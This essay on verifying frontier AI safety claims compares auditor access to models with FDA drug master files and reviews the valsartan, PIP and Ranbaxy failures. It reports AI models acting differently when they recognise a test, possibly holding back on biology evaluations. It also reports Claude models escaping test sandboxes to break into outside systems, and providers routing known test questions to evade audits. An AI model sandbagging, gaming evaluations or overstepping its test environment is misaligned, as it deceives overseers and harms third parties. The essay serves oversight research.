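# How regulators can verify frontier AI safety claims without seeing proprietary weights or data

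## What has to be checked, what is secret and who must be trusted

Companies that develop advanced AI publish claims about the dangers of their models, the safeguards around them and their own safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim of this kind is true. This is hard for outsiders to do for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or within about a year of the state of the art. The strongest of these run on their developers' own servers. Customers send questions and receive answers through an interface called an API, without ever having a copy of the model.

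Up to three parties take part in a check. The developer builds the model and makes the claim. The regulator is the public authority that must decide whether to rely on that claim. The auditor, if there is one, is an outside body that examines the evidence and reports on it.

Suppose a developer claims that a publicly available model gives no significant help to someone trying to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic made a similar claim in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report published alongside those models. The report uses two thresholds. A model at "CB-1" could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a model at "CB-2" could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three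 weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also placed that model below CB-2. Like Anthropic, other developers rate their own models on scales they wrote. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) records that OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 "High" for biology and chemistry, while Google DeepMind puts Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own "Critical Capability Level".

A published test score does not prove a safety claim, partly because a developer can run many tests and publish only the result it likes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, where Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer would be tempted to publish its lowest score instead of its highest.

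Someone also has to decide what a score means. In Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that this falls short of CB-2, but asked what higher number would have met the threshold. Whether a model gives "significant help" is a judgement made by the company that wants to sell it.

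### What developers keep secret

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's filters. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training a leading commercial model in the tens of millions of dollars, which is reason enough to guard the weights. The paper adds that companies and governments increasingly treat theft of weights as a national security issue.

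Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between a question and an answer. Developers guard them because an outsider with enough of them might reconstruct parts of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that even the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal its size and architecture. Checkpoints are versions of the model saved at various points during training. A stolen checkpoint is a working model, and an early one may not yet have been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

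Developers have more mixed motives for hiding training data. The data is expensive to assemble and valuable to competitors, and it may contain personal information that privacy law forbids the developer to share. Secrecy can also shield a developer from copyright claims, a less respectable motive that Bucknall and colleagues list too.

Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and using separate filters, called classifiers, to screen questions and answers. A detailed description of these safeguards would help attackers get around them. It would also help competitors, since robust safeguards make a model easier to sell.

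### The five links

A test result supports the opening claim only if five things hold:

1. The test is valid: a low score really does mean little help with developing a weapon.
2. The tester ran it as stated.
3. The tester ran it on the stated model.
4. That model is the one the public now uses.
5. Nothing relevant has changed since.

If any one of these links fails, the score no longer supports the claim, and recent evidence shows problems with each link.

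Validity is the hardest to secure, because different tests of the same generation of models have produced different results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks of tasks in a real laboratory that model the making of a virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core sequence, compared with four of the 77 who also had leading AI models with the safety classifiers off. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer and found that AI models from roughly the same period made them 4.16 times as accurate.

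A developer could accurately cite the laboratory trial as finding "no significant help", and a critic could accurately cite the computer study to dispute it. The laboratory result is also weaker reassurance than it looks, because so few people finished in either group that the trial had little power to detect a difference. A later pooled analysis estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both studies used models that are now well over a year old.

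Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, internal readings linked a specific choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the behaviour. The audit did not concern biology, but a low score on a biology test could likewise reflect a model that holds back when it recognises a test. Anthropic's reviewers found signs of this awareness with tools that read the model's internals, which an auditor who sees only the answers does not have.

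A developer can run a test incorrectly without being dishonest. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and broke into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic found them only when it reread its transcripts, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar break-in. Until then, Anthropic could have sincerely described those tests as closed exercises and been wrong. In a biology test, someone might forget to switch off a filter, which would lower the score and make the underlying model look safer than it is.

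Regulators also have to check which model the tester had. In a recent example, the independent evaluator METR (2026) published observations on Mythos 5.2 that date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model on 9 November. METR is open about this, but outsiders depend largely on Anthropic to know how closely the snapshot matches the released model.

A regulator often cannot tell from the answers alone whether a provider has substituted another model for the one it claims to run. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed copy of the same model, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Earlier work with the same set-up had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, so this approach easily catches crude substitutions but misses subtle ones.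 Newer methods do better. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for a provider that sends only a tenth of requests to a substitute. The test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarms below 7% on honest services. But methods of this kind compare the answers with a trusted reference for the claimed model, which the regulator usually lacks when the model is secret.

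The model in public use can be hard to define. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user who asks Fable 5 about biology may therefore get an answer from different weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model but have different safeguards. A claim about "the deployed model" therefore has to cover the weights, the filters and the routing. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could exploit routing by recognising known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

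Finally, a sound result can go out of date within days. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of a set of 542 biology questions, some hazardous and some harmless. Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, the share of harmless questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused almost all the hazardous ones. More worryingly, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. SecureBio traces both shifts to API-level blocks outside the model itself, so a regulator who had checked only that the weights were unchanged would have missed them.

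### Claims about what a company did

Many safety claims concern a company's conduct, and testing a model cannot verify those claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers how the company monitors its models in internal use, how it secures the weights and how it reviews a model before staff begin to use it. Questioning the model would not tell an auditor whether the monitoring was switched on in June. The evidence is in logs, access records and employees' memories. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and interview staff, because a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. In an interview with Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with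 none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily."

An outside evaluation does not necessarily verify a developer's claim. Anthropic said in September that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of development because of AI. METR (2026) examined a closely related question for Opus 5.5, with ten business days of API access for its capability tests, but cautioned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

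### Secret from whom

Material can be kept secret from the public and competitors, from the auditor, or from the regulator, but developers speak of confidentiality without distinguishing these. Drug regulation fully provides only the first kind, because officials read the manufacturer's secrets, including the drug master files that suppliers lodge with them. When METR tests a model through an API, the weights are kept secret from the auditor. Developers have some reason for this, since an evaluator who serves several companies can carry know-how from one to another. Cryptographic proofs and secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor, are meant to provide all three kinds of secrecy, so that a regulator can check a fact about a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

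A developer's reason for keeping information secret affects whether it can justify withholding that information from a regulator. Commercially valuable information keeps its value after officials read it, as long as they keep it confidential. But weights stolen from a ministry do the same harm as weights stolen from the developer, and every extra copy is another target. The risk of theft is therefore a serious argument against handing over weights, but a much weaker one against showing an official the minutes of a safety meeting. Where the developer and the regulator disagree, the outcome depends on the regulator's legal powers.

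Auditors also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If the questions pass through the developer's own API, the developer can record them, and a model trained on them will produce a meaningless score. Bucknall and colleagues give this as a reason why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully held-out set. In biology, the questions may also be hazardous.

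### Degrees of access, and four questions

Charnock and colleagues sort an auditor's access to a model into three levels.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Put questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | Little about how the developer built the model |
| Grey-box | See some internal signals, such as next-word probabilities or some activations; train the model further on the auditor's own data | Details of architecture; ways round the safeguards |
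| White-box | See and work on the weights and internals in full, and inspect the filters directly | Potentially enough to recover parts of the weights |

Structured access can give an auditor white-box access, through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Black-box access varies greatly in value. An auditor who can question only the public version may be unable to tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or refuses to share it. If the developer turns off the filters and provides a version that was not trained to refuse, the auditor can measure what the model knows without seeing its internals.

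Regulators can compare arrangements as different as a drug inspection and a cryptographic proof by asking who sees the secret, what the check establishes, whom the regulator must trust, and how the check can fail unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, based largely on how much the auditor must trust the company. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on the company's own statements, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

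In its work on Mythos 5.2, for example, METR saw the model's answers, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, while the weights stayed with Anthropic. This supported a judgement about an early snapshot's ability to do AI research, but no judgement about biology. A regulator who relied on the work would have to trust METR's competence and the information Anthropic provided, knowing that Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary before METR signed it off. The September test results would not show whether the released model differed from the snapshot in some way that mattered.

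## How drug regulators read files that applicants may not see

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A company that sells tablets often buys the active ingredient from a supplier. Regulators need to know how the supplier makes it, because the process affects which impurities end up in the tablet. But the supplier may not want its customer to know, since the customer could copy the process or take it to a cheaper rival. In the United States, the supplier can send the details straight to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a confidential drug master file. The tablet company cites the file in its own application without reading it.

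### From the supplier to the reviewer

FDA's *Drug Master Files (DMFs)* notes that no statute or regulation requires suppliers to submit these files, and a supplier willing to share its information can give it directly to the applicant. FDA's *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)* says that packaging manufacturers, for example, need a master file only if they want to keep information from the applicant. Other files cover active ingredients, inactive ingredients such as colourings, and reference material such as clinical data.

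When a file arrives, FDA staff check that the paperwork is complete and send the supplier an acknowledgement with a file number. They do not yet judge the science. Under *Drug master files* (2011), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that FDA still applies, the agency ordinarily neither approves nor disapproves a master file, and reads it only as part of reviewing an application. A file number is therefore evidence that a supplier has sent FDA some documents, not that the supplier's process is sound.

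A drug maker that wants to rely on the file needs a letter of authorization from the supplier. Johnson (2026), an FDA supervisor, tells suppliers in *Letters of Authorization* that the agency will not review a file without one. Under FDA's *SOPP 8301* (2026), the procedure for master files at the agency's biologics centre, the supplier signs a letter naming the file and the drug maker, adds it to the file and sends the drug maker a copy to include in its application. The letter allows FDA to consult the file on the drug maker's behalf, but does not allow the drug maker to see it. Each drug maker needs its own letter, and citing another company's application is not enough.

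FDA assumes that a drug maker uses everything in the file unless the letter narrows it. Johnson gives the example of a supplier with two plants, one of which FDA has never inspected. A drug maker buys only from the other plant, but the letter covers the whole file, so FDA declines to approve the drug maker's application because of the uninspected plant. The supplier can fix this by rewriting the letter to name only the plant the drug maker uses.

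Once the application and the letter are in place, FDA's scientists read the file. In a talk to the industry, *Factors that Can Facilitate Assessment of Type II Drug Master Files (DMFs)*, Skoda (2026) listed what they look for in a file on an active ingredient: data on how each impurity arises and which later step removes it, a list of every plant and its function, and a clear note of any other master files it cites. Because a supplier may have its own suppliers, FDA may have to read several linked confidential files to assess one tablet.

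At the biologics centre, reviewers typically write two memos. The memo on the master file contains the supplier's details and stays with that file. The memo on the application records only which file the applicant cited, why, and whether the file was adequate. FDA separates them to avoid accidentally releasing the supplier's secrets when someone requests the application's records under the Freedom of Information Act.

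FDA also divides its criticism between the supplier and the applicant. If the file does not support the application, FDA sends the supplier a letter explaining each deficiency. The applicant learns only that the file is inadequate and may learn the general subject. An applicant can therefore have its product delayed by deficiencies that it is not allowed to read about and must rely on its supplier to fix. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that an industry group, the Combination Products Coalition, also complained that FDA sometimes discusses a deficiency with the supplier without telling the applicant, or tells it late. The group asked FDA to notify the applicant within a day and give the supplier's deadline for responding, but no proprietary details. Under the biologics centre's procedure, staff must already notify both companies at the same time, so the complaint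 is partly about whether they follow it in practice.

### Earlier checks for generic drugs

A supplier can wait a long time for FDA to review the science in its file, because the review doesn't start until an application cites the file. For generic drugs, whose manufacturers pay fees towards the cost of review, FDA has added two earlier checks.

The first is a completeness check on files for active ingredients. FDA aims to finish it within 60 days. Files that pass go on a public list, so generic drug makers know they can cite them. The check does not replace the full scientific review. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* records 358 completeness checks in fiscal year 2024 and 322 in fiscal year 2025.

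FDA receives many more files than that. PharmaCompass' *DMF filings rise 4.5% in Q3 2025* (2025), a tally by a commercial information service, lists 339 new files of the type that covers active ingredients in the first quarter of 2025 and 323 in the third. Together, that is about twice as many files as FDA checked for completeness in the whole fiscal year. So FDA archives most new files after checking only their paperwork.

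The second is an early scientific review, six months before the planned application. FDA's *Review of Drug Master Files in Advance of Certain ANDA Submissions* (2024) limits it to files that FDA has not yet assessed in substance, and to cases with some public benefit, such as drugs in shortage or with few competitors. The supplier must explicitly give FDA permission to start reading. Few suppliers use this route. FDA's *Generic Drugs Program Fiscal Year 2025 Activities Report* records 16 requests, of which the agency granted 15 and completed 12.

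It is harder to tell how often FDA finds a file deficient. The agency sends a supplier a "first adequate" letter the first time a review leaves no open questions about the file. FDA counted 301 of these letters in fiscal 2023, 394 in 2024 and 161 in 2025. New generic applications also fell in 2025, from 712 to 468. The letter counts do not give a deficiency rate, because a letter may follow several rounds of questions and may concern a file that arrived years earlier. FDA also counted 42 first-round email exchanges to clarify deficiency letters in 2025, but that count omits letters that suppliers understood without asking.

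### Keeping the file true

A review covers the process as it stood when the reviewers read the file. If the supplier later makes a technical change, it must amend the file and notify every affected drug maker in advance. The notice must include enough detail for the drug maker to determine how to report the change to FDA. In the amendment's cover letter, the supplier lists the affected drug makers and confirms that it has notified them.

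The supplier should also send an annual report that summarises the year's amendments, lists the companies that may cite the file and those that have lost permission, and includes a signed statement that the file is current. The supplier may not use the report to disclose a change for the first time. If it stops sending reports and ignores FDA's reminders, FDA can close the file, and drug makers that cite it can then no longer rely on it to support their products.

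These duties address the last of the five links, that nothing relevant has changed since the check, but they depend heavily on the supplier's honesty and judgement. Under the biologics centre's procedure, reviewers take up an amendment when a drug maker tells FDA that the supplier has notified it of a change affecting the drug maker's product. If the supplier tells nobody about a change, nothing prompts a review.

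### One supplier, two drug makers and a new solvent

Suppose a supplier, Halden, sells the same active ingredient to two drug makers, Corvo and Merrow. Corvo's patients take up to 1,000 milligrams a day, while Merrow's, who have a different condition, take at most 50. Halden has one master file and has written a letter of authorization for each company.

Halden decides to switch to a new solvent that gives a better yield. Its tests show that the new process leaves five parts per million of an impurity that may damage DNA. International guidelines set a default limit of 1.5 micrograms a day for impurities of this kind in long-term use. The amount a patient swallows depends on the dose:

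| | Largest daily dose | Impurity per day at 5 parts per million | Within 1.5 micrograms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvo | 1,000 mg | 5 micrograms | No |
| Merrow | 50 mg | 0.25 micrograms | Yes |

Before making the switch, Halden amends its file with a summary of the change, the reasons for it and the supporting data. It also tells both drug makers about the change in advance, without giving them the details of the chemistry. Each drug maker then files a supplement to its own application, and FDA's reviewers read the amended file once for each product.

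FDA finds the file adequate for Merrow's product but not for Corvo's, so it asks Halden in writing how it will remove more of the impurity. Corvo learns only that the file no longer supports its product, and perhaps that the problem concerns impurities. Corvo can press Halden for a solution, ask it to keep making the ingredient the old way, or look for another supplier. Halden's process is the same for both products, but a general approval of the file would have been wrong for Corvo's.

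The example goes well because Halden looked for the impurity and reported it. If Halden had treated the new solvent as a routine improvement and never run the test, it could have sincerely filed an amendment that was complete in form but wrong. The drug makers would have had little reason to test for an impurity nobody had mentioned. Reviewers might have spotted the risk from the chemistry, but they can miss such risks, as they did with valsartan, a blood-pressure drug that reached patients with a probable carcinogen in it. If Halden had made the switch without telling anyone, its next annual report would still have described the file as current.

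### The European version gives the applicant a part

The European Union's similar arrangement, the active substance master file, has two parts. The open part, now usually called the applicant's part, outlines how the supplier makes the ingredient and covers its properties, likely impurities, specifications and stability. The restricted part contains the details a competitor would want, such as the conditions at each step, the controls during manufacture and the data showing that the process works reliably. The applicant receives the open part and includes it in its own application. The regulator receives both parts, along with a letter of access that works much like the American letter of authorization.

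An annex to the EU's medicines directive, 2001/83/EC, requires the supplier to give the applicant all the data the applicant needs to take responsibility for the medicine. The supplier must also promise in writing to keep batches consistent and not to change the process or the specifications without telling the applicant.

Because of that responsibility, the company that holds the licence must decide which tests to run on each delivery, investigate when a patient reports something odd and recall a bad batch. It cannot do this well if it knows only the ingredient's name and price. American drug makers need the same information, but a letter of authorization doesn't entitle them to see any of the file, so they have to negotiate with the supplier for it. Skoda encourages suppliers to tell drug makers at least which manufacturing plants are involved.

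Both systems limit this secrecy for biological medicines. Since March 2024, a US rule has barred most applications to sell these medicines from relying on a master file for the active substance, although applications to run clinical trials still may. The European scheme also excludes biological active substances. These substances are complex and often made by living cells, and a small change in the process can alter them in ways that tests of the finished medicine do not reliably detect. Regulators therefore expect the licence holder to know and control the process. This is a reason for caution about using master files for AI models, since tests of a finished model do not fully reveal its behaviour either.

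### Files for devices, software and models

Manufacturers of medical devices can also submit master files. A device file may describe a component, a plant or a manufacturing method, and it can support several kinds of device application. FDA's biologics centre handles these files much like drug files, with the same letters and two-track deficiency notices. When several FDA centres need the same file, the supplier has to know which one should hold it. *FDA guidance outlines where to send “cross-center” master files* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports on draft guidance meant to settle this.

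Some master files already concern software. FDA's *Type V Drug Master Files* announced draft guidance in 2019 on files for the electronic or software parts of products that combine a drug with a device. In March 2025 the agency held a webinar on "model master files", which companies can use to submit computer models in support of generic drug applications. Confidential review can therefore cover more than chemical recipes, though FDA needs staff who can judge each kind of file.

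### What stands behind the paper

FDA sends inspectors to check that a plant follows the process described in its file, because documents alone cannot prove it. Inspectors can visit any plant connected with the file, and their colleagues may read the file to prepare for the visit. In fiscal 2025 FDA carried out 182 routine inspections of plants that make active ingredients for generic drugs, 152 of them abroad. In 112 of the 182, inspectors left a written list of objectionable conditions, although most such lists lead to no enforcement. FDA can also rely on inspections by regulators in the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

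Inspectors seldom visit an ingredient plant specifically for a new application. In a year when it approved 689 generic drugs, FDA counted six pre-approval inspections of plants that make only active ingredients, and two of plants that also make finished drugs. For most of those approvals it must have relied on routine visits, earlier records or partner regulators. Action against a bad plant is also slow. The median time was 169 days from the inspectors' list to a formal warning letter, and 945 days from the letter to a resolution.

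FDA can also ask the applicant for samples of the ingredient and the finished drug. A laboratory can test these without relying on what the supplier wrote. But the laboratory still has to know what to look for, and a standard purity test can miss an unexpected contaminant.

The law discourages suppliers from lying to FDA and reviewers from leaking what they read. Knowingly making a false statement to FDA about something material is a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. American prosecutors may struggle to reach a manager at a foreign plant, but FDA can have the plant's shipments stopped at the border, which directly threatens the business. Reviewers face criminal penalties if they disclose trade secrets from the files, which gives suppliers some reason to tell FDA what they would never tell a customer.

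### A regulator that can read the whole file

FDA's reviewers can read everything in a master file and ask for what is missing. The system works only if they also understand what they read, and that takes a large and expensive staff. In fiscal 2025 FDA's pharmaceutical quality office had the equivalent of about 686 full-time employees working on generic drugs, and the generic drug programme as a whole cost $734 million.

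Even that staff sometimes has to develop new scientific methods before it can judge an application. When a company applied to sell the first generic version of liraglutide, an injected diabetes drug, reviewers needed to know whether its molecules clustered in the same way as the original's. FDA's scientists developed more sensitive ways to measure this using nuclear magnetic resonance, and the agency approved the drug in December 2024. Without those methods, an official with full access to the application might still have been unable to tell whether the two drugs matched in this respect.

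The reviewers' expertise matters even more with a master file, because few other people can check their work. The drug maker has not seen the confidential details, and neither have outside scientists who might otherwise notice a mistake.

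## Three cases in which confidential review missed a danger

Confidential review can fail because the reviewers misunderstand what they read, as with valsartan; because an auditor sees only what a company has prepared, as with PIP breast implants; or because the file is false, as with the drug maker Ranbaxy.

### Valsartan: a danger that nobody recognised

In November 2011 Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that supplied the active ingredient for valsartan blood-pressure tablets to their makers, approved a change to its manufacturing process. FDA's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), a warning letter to the company, records that Huahai wanted a higher yield and lower costs. The change introduced a new solvent. FDA blacked out the solvent's name in the published letter, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has since identified it publicly as dimethylformamide.

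EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) explains how N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen, formed during the manufacture of valsartan. One step uses azide, and manufacturers destroyed the leftover azide with sodium nitrite, usually in acid. The solvent, dimethylformamide, can break down into dimethylamine, which reacts with nitrite in acid to form NDMA. Huahai had not considered what the solvent's breakdown products might do.

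Huahai had a chance to notice the NDMA. Its laboratory checked each batch for leftover solvents with a test that shows a peak for every substance it detects. Tests on batches from 2012 showed at least one unidentified peak in the region where NDMA would appear. Huahai told FDA's investigators that it had dismissed such a peak as noise. On 6 June 2018, a customer that had run its own solvent test complained about an unknown peak, which turned out to be NDMA.

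FDA's *Q&A on angiotensin II receptor blocker (ARB) medication class investigation* reports that FDA learned of the problem on 19 June from Prinston Pharmaceuticals, an American maker of valsartan products. The European Union opened a formal review on 5 July. FDA inspected the plant that summer and put Huahai on an import alert in September. Huahai had concluded that only one of its processes was affected, but FDA found NDMA in batches from another process that did not use the suspect solvent.

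The worst batches were far over the limits that regulators later set. EMA's *Assessment report* (2019) lists one with 10 parts per million of NDMA. A patient taking valsartan's highest usual dose from that batch, 320 milligrams a day, would have swallowed 3.2 micrograms of NDMA daily, about 33 times the eventual limit of 96 nanograms. Spinei (2019), in *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities*, gave EMA's worst-case estimate for long-term users of Huahai's valsartan as 29.5 extra cancers per 100,000 people. Regulators generally accept one per 100,000. The estimate is theoretical and small beside the ordinary lifetime risk of cancer, which Spinei put at one in two.

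### How much did secrecy contribute?

Tablet makers could not read the confidential part of Huahai's file. In Europe, a supplier can use a master file or obtain a certificate of suitability, which a European body issues after reading the supplier's documents. Either route can keep manufacturing details from the company that holds the medicine's licence. *Prevention of Contamination with Nitrosamine Impurities* (Hirschlerová, 2019), a Czech regulator's talk at EMA, lists this secrecy among the system's weaknesses, because the licence holder cannot pass its legal responsibility for the medicine to the supplier.

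But regulators had access to information that the tablet makers could not see. BioPharma Dive reported that Scott Gottlieb, then head of FDA, said he believed the agency had known about the change in Huahai's process. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA Updates Investigation into Sartan Products; Notes Drug Shortages* quotes an agency statement that neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how NDMA could form in this process. FDA nevertheless rejected Huahai's defence that predicting NDMA went beyond normal industry practice, thereby holding the supplier to a standard that FDA's own reviewers had not met.

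European reviewers often had less information. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Nitrosamine Impurities in Medicinal Products* (2020), by three consultants, reports that suppliers' documents seldom identified sodium nitrite, and sometimes listed it as a raw material but left it out of the process description. Some suppliers added it when they scaled up production, and could avoid close review by reporting this as a minor change. Some contamination came from recycled solvents, but suppliers did not include solvent recovery in the process they declared. A regulator with the right to read the whole file could therefore still lack the information it needed to identify the danger.

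Inspections did not catch the danger either. *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* (Brennan, 2018) reports that FDA inspectors found quality defects at Huahai in November 2016 and May 2017. *Nitrosamine Impurities In Medicines* (Unger, 2020) summarises the European regulators' "lessons learnt" report, which found that inspectors did not routinely examine whether a supplier had studied its process well enough when developing it. In those studies, a chemist would have had to ask what else the new solvent could produce.

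Other manufacturers made similar mistakes, which is the best evidence that secrecy was not the main cause. By the end of January 2019, European authorities had suspended certificates for valsartan from seven manufacturers in China, India and Mexico. Each company's chemists had full access to their own process. If they missed the danger, a tablet maker's chemists might well have missed it too.

Secrecy probably reduced the chance that someone would ask the right question, and it made the response harder. When EMA asked licence holders about candesartan, a related drug, many sent information from their suppliers or manufacturers instead of their own risk assessments. Official laboratories did not always have the suppliers' test methods. Regulators also struggled to work out which medicines contained which supplier's ingredient. Better records could have solved that problem without making any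 recipe public.

In September 2019, European regulators told companies to assess their medicines for nitrosamines, the family of chemicals that includes NDMA, and to test any that might be at risk. They later began requiring a nitrosamine risk assessment with each new application. The "lessons learnt" report of June 2020 made 40 recommendations, including more training for reviewers and a better flow of information from suppliers to licence holders. EMA says regulators had addressed most of them by April 2025.

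Companies disagreed about how much secrecy to remove. EMA's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020) shows that Medicines for Europe, which represents makers of generic drugs, wanted suppliers to share data with licence holders but opposed putting detailed data in the licence holder's own application. EFPIA, which represents research-based drug companies, said it would welcome a rule requiring suppliers with certificates to tell licence holders more. A licence holder's right to audit is of little use if suppliers obstruct it, and a third group, AESGP, complained that some suppliers restrict their customers' audits, withhold documents or charge auditors as much as £5,000 to enter a site.

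### PIP: an auditor who saw what the company prepared

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made breast implants. Under European law, it needed a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to check medical devices. Many notified bodies are private companies, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company.

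PIP's approved design specified a medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier, NuSil. The company filled most of its implants with its own cheaper gel, made with industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to French police that staff hid the evidence before TÜV's visits. Regulators, surgeons and patients did not know about the substitution either.

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that period it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out these facts in its 2017 judgment in *Schmitt*, a case brought by a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sought €40,000 in damages and argued that TÜV would have learned from delivery notes and invoices that PIP was not using the approved gel.

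France's medicines regulator uncovered the fraud when it inspected the plant in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often, and stopped their sale at the end of the month. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had them. A British expert group under Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the National Health Service, concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a long-term threat to health. In 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison for aggravated fraud.

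An outsider, the FDA, had found problems at PIP much earlier. It inspected the plant in May 2000 because PIP wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the United States, and it sent Mas a warning letter listing serious manufacturing failures. The letter did not expose the fraud because it did not concern the silicone gel, but it would have given anyone auditing PIP a reason to inspect it more closely.

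In *Schmitt*, the Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. The directive then in force allowed unannounced visits but did not require them. However, a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the rules had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court left the conditions for compensation to national law.

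National courts then ruled differently. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In a separate case in 2020, it held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients for failing in its duties, and sent the claim back to a lower court to decide whether TÜV had failed in them. In France, the Court of Cassation overturned a ruling in TÜV's favour in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021. TÜV had long maintained that it was a victim of PIP's fraud.

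In 2013, before these judgments, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least once every three years and check that the quantity of raw material a manufacturer buys or makes matches the number of devices it produces. The second check is meant to catch frauds like PIP's. A company can hide drums of silicone for a day, but it would have to falsify years of purchasing records to explain how it made so many implants from so little approved gel. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory, but required them only once every five years.

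### Ranbaxy: a file with false data in it

Ranbaxy was one of India's largest generic drug makers and sold many drugs in the United States. FDA reviewers could read its applications in full, including data that competitors and the public could not see, but some of the data was false.

Part of the fraud concerned stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps its quality. A manufacturer stores samples under controlled conditions and tests them at set intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. When Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013, the US Department of Justice described tests done weeks or months after the dates the company had reported to the FDA. Ranbaxy had run some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. Such results cannot show how a drug changes over time, but false dates make them look like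 a normal series.

A reviewer who read only the reported results would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Someone at the plant could have compared the dates with the laboratory's original records. Dinesh Thakur had investigated the company's data as a Ranbaxy executive. He left in 2005 and took his concerns to the FDA that year.

FDA inspected Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in northern India early in 2006 but did not block imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs until September 2008. In February 2009 the agency announced that the plant had falsified data in approved and pending applications, and it stopped reviewing applications that relied on the plant's data. Even with an insider's help, FDA took about three years to restrict the drugs and longer to say publicly that the data was false.

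In 2013, Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to three felony counts over substandard drugs and four of knowingly making false statements to FDA. It paid $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, for a total of $500 million. Thakur received about $48.6 million of the civil settlement under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. He had taken a serious personal risk, and few employees could count on such a reward when deciding whether to speak.

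A court-approved agreement in 2012 had already required Ranbaxy to hire outside experts to audit its data and to withdraw any application in which they found a pattern of irregularities. But FDA continued to announce most of its foreign inspections in advance, while it usually inspected American plants without warning. The agency did not say it would expand unannounced inspections abroad until May 2025.

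### What would have caught each failure

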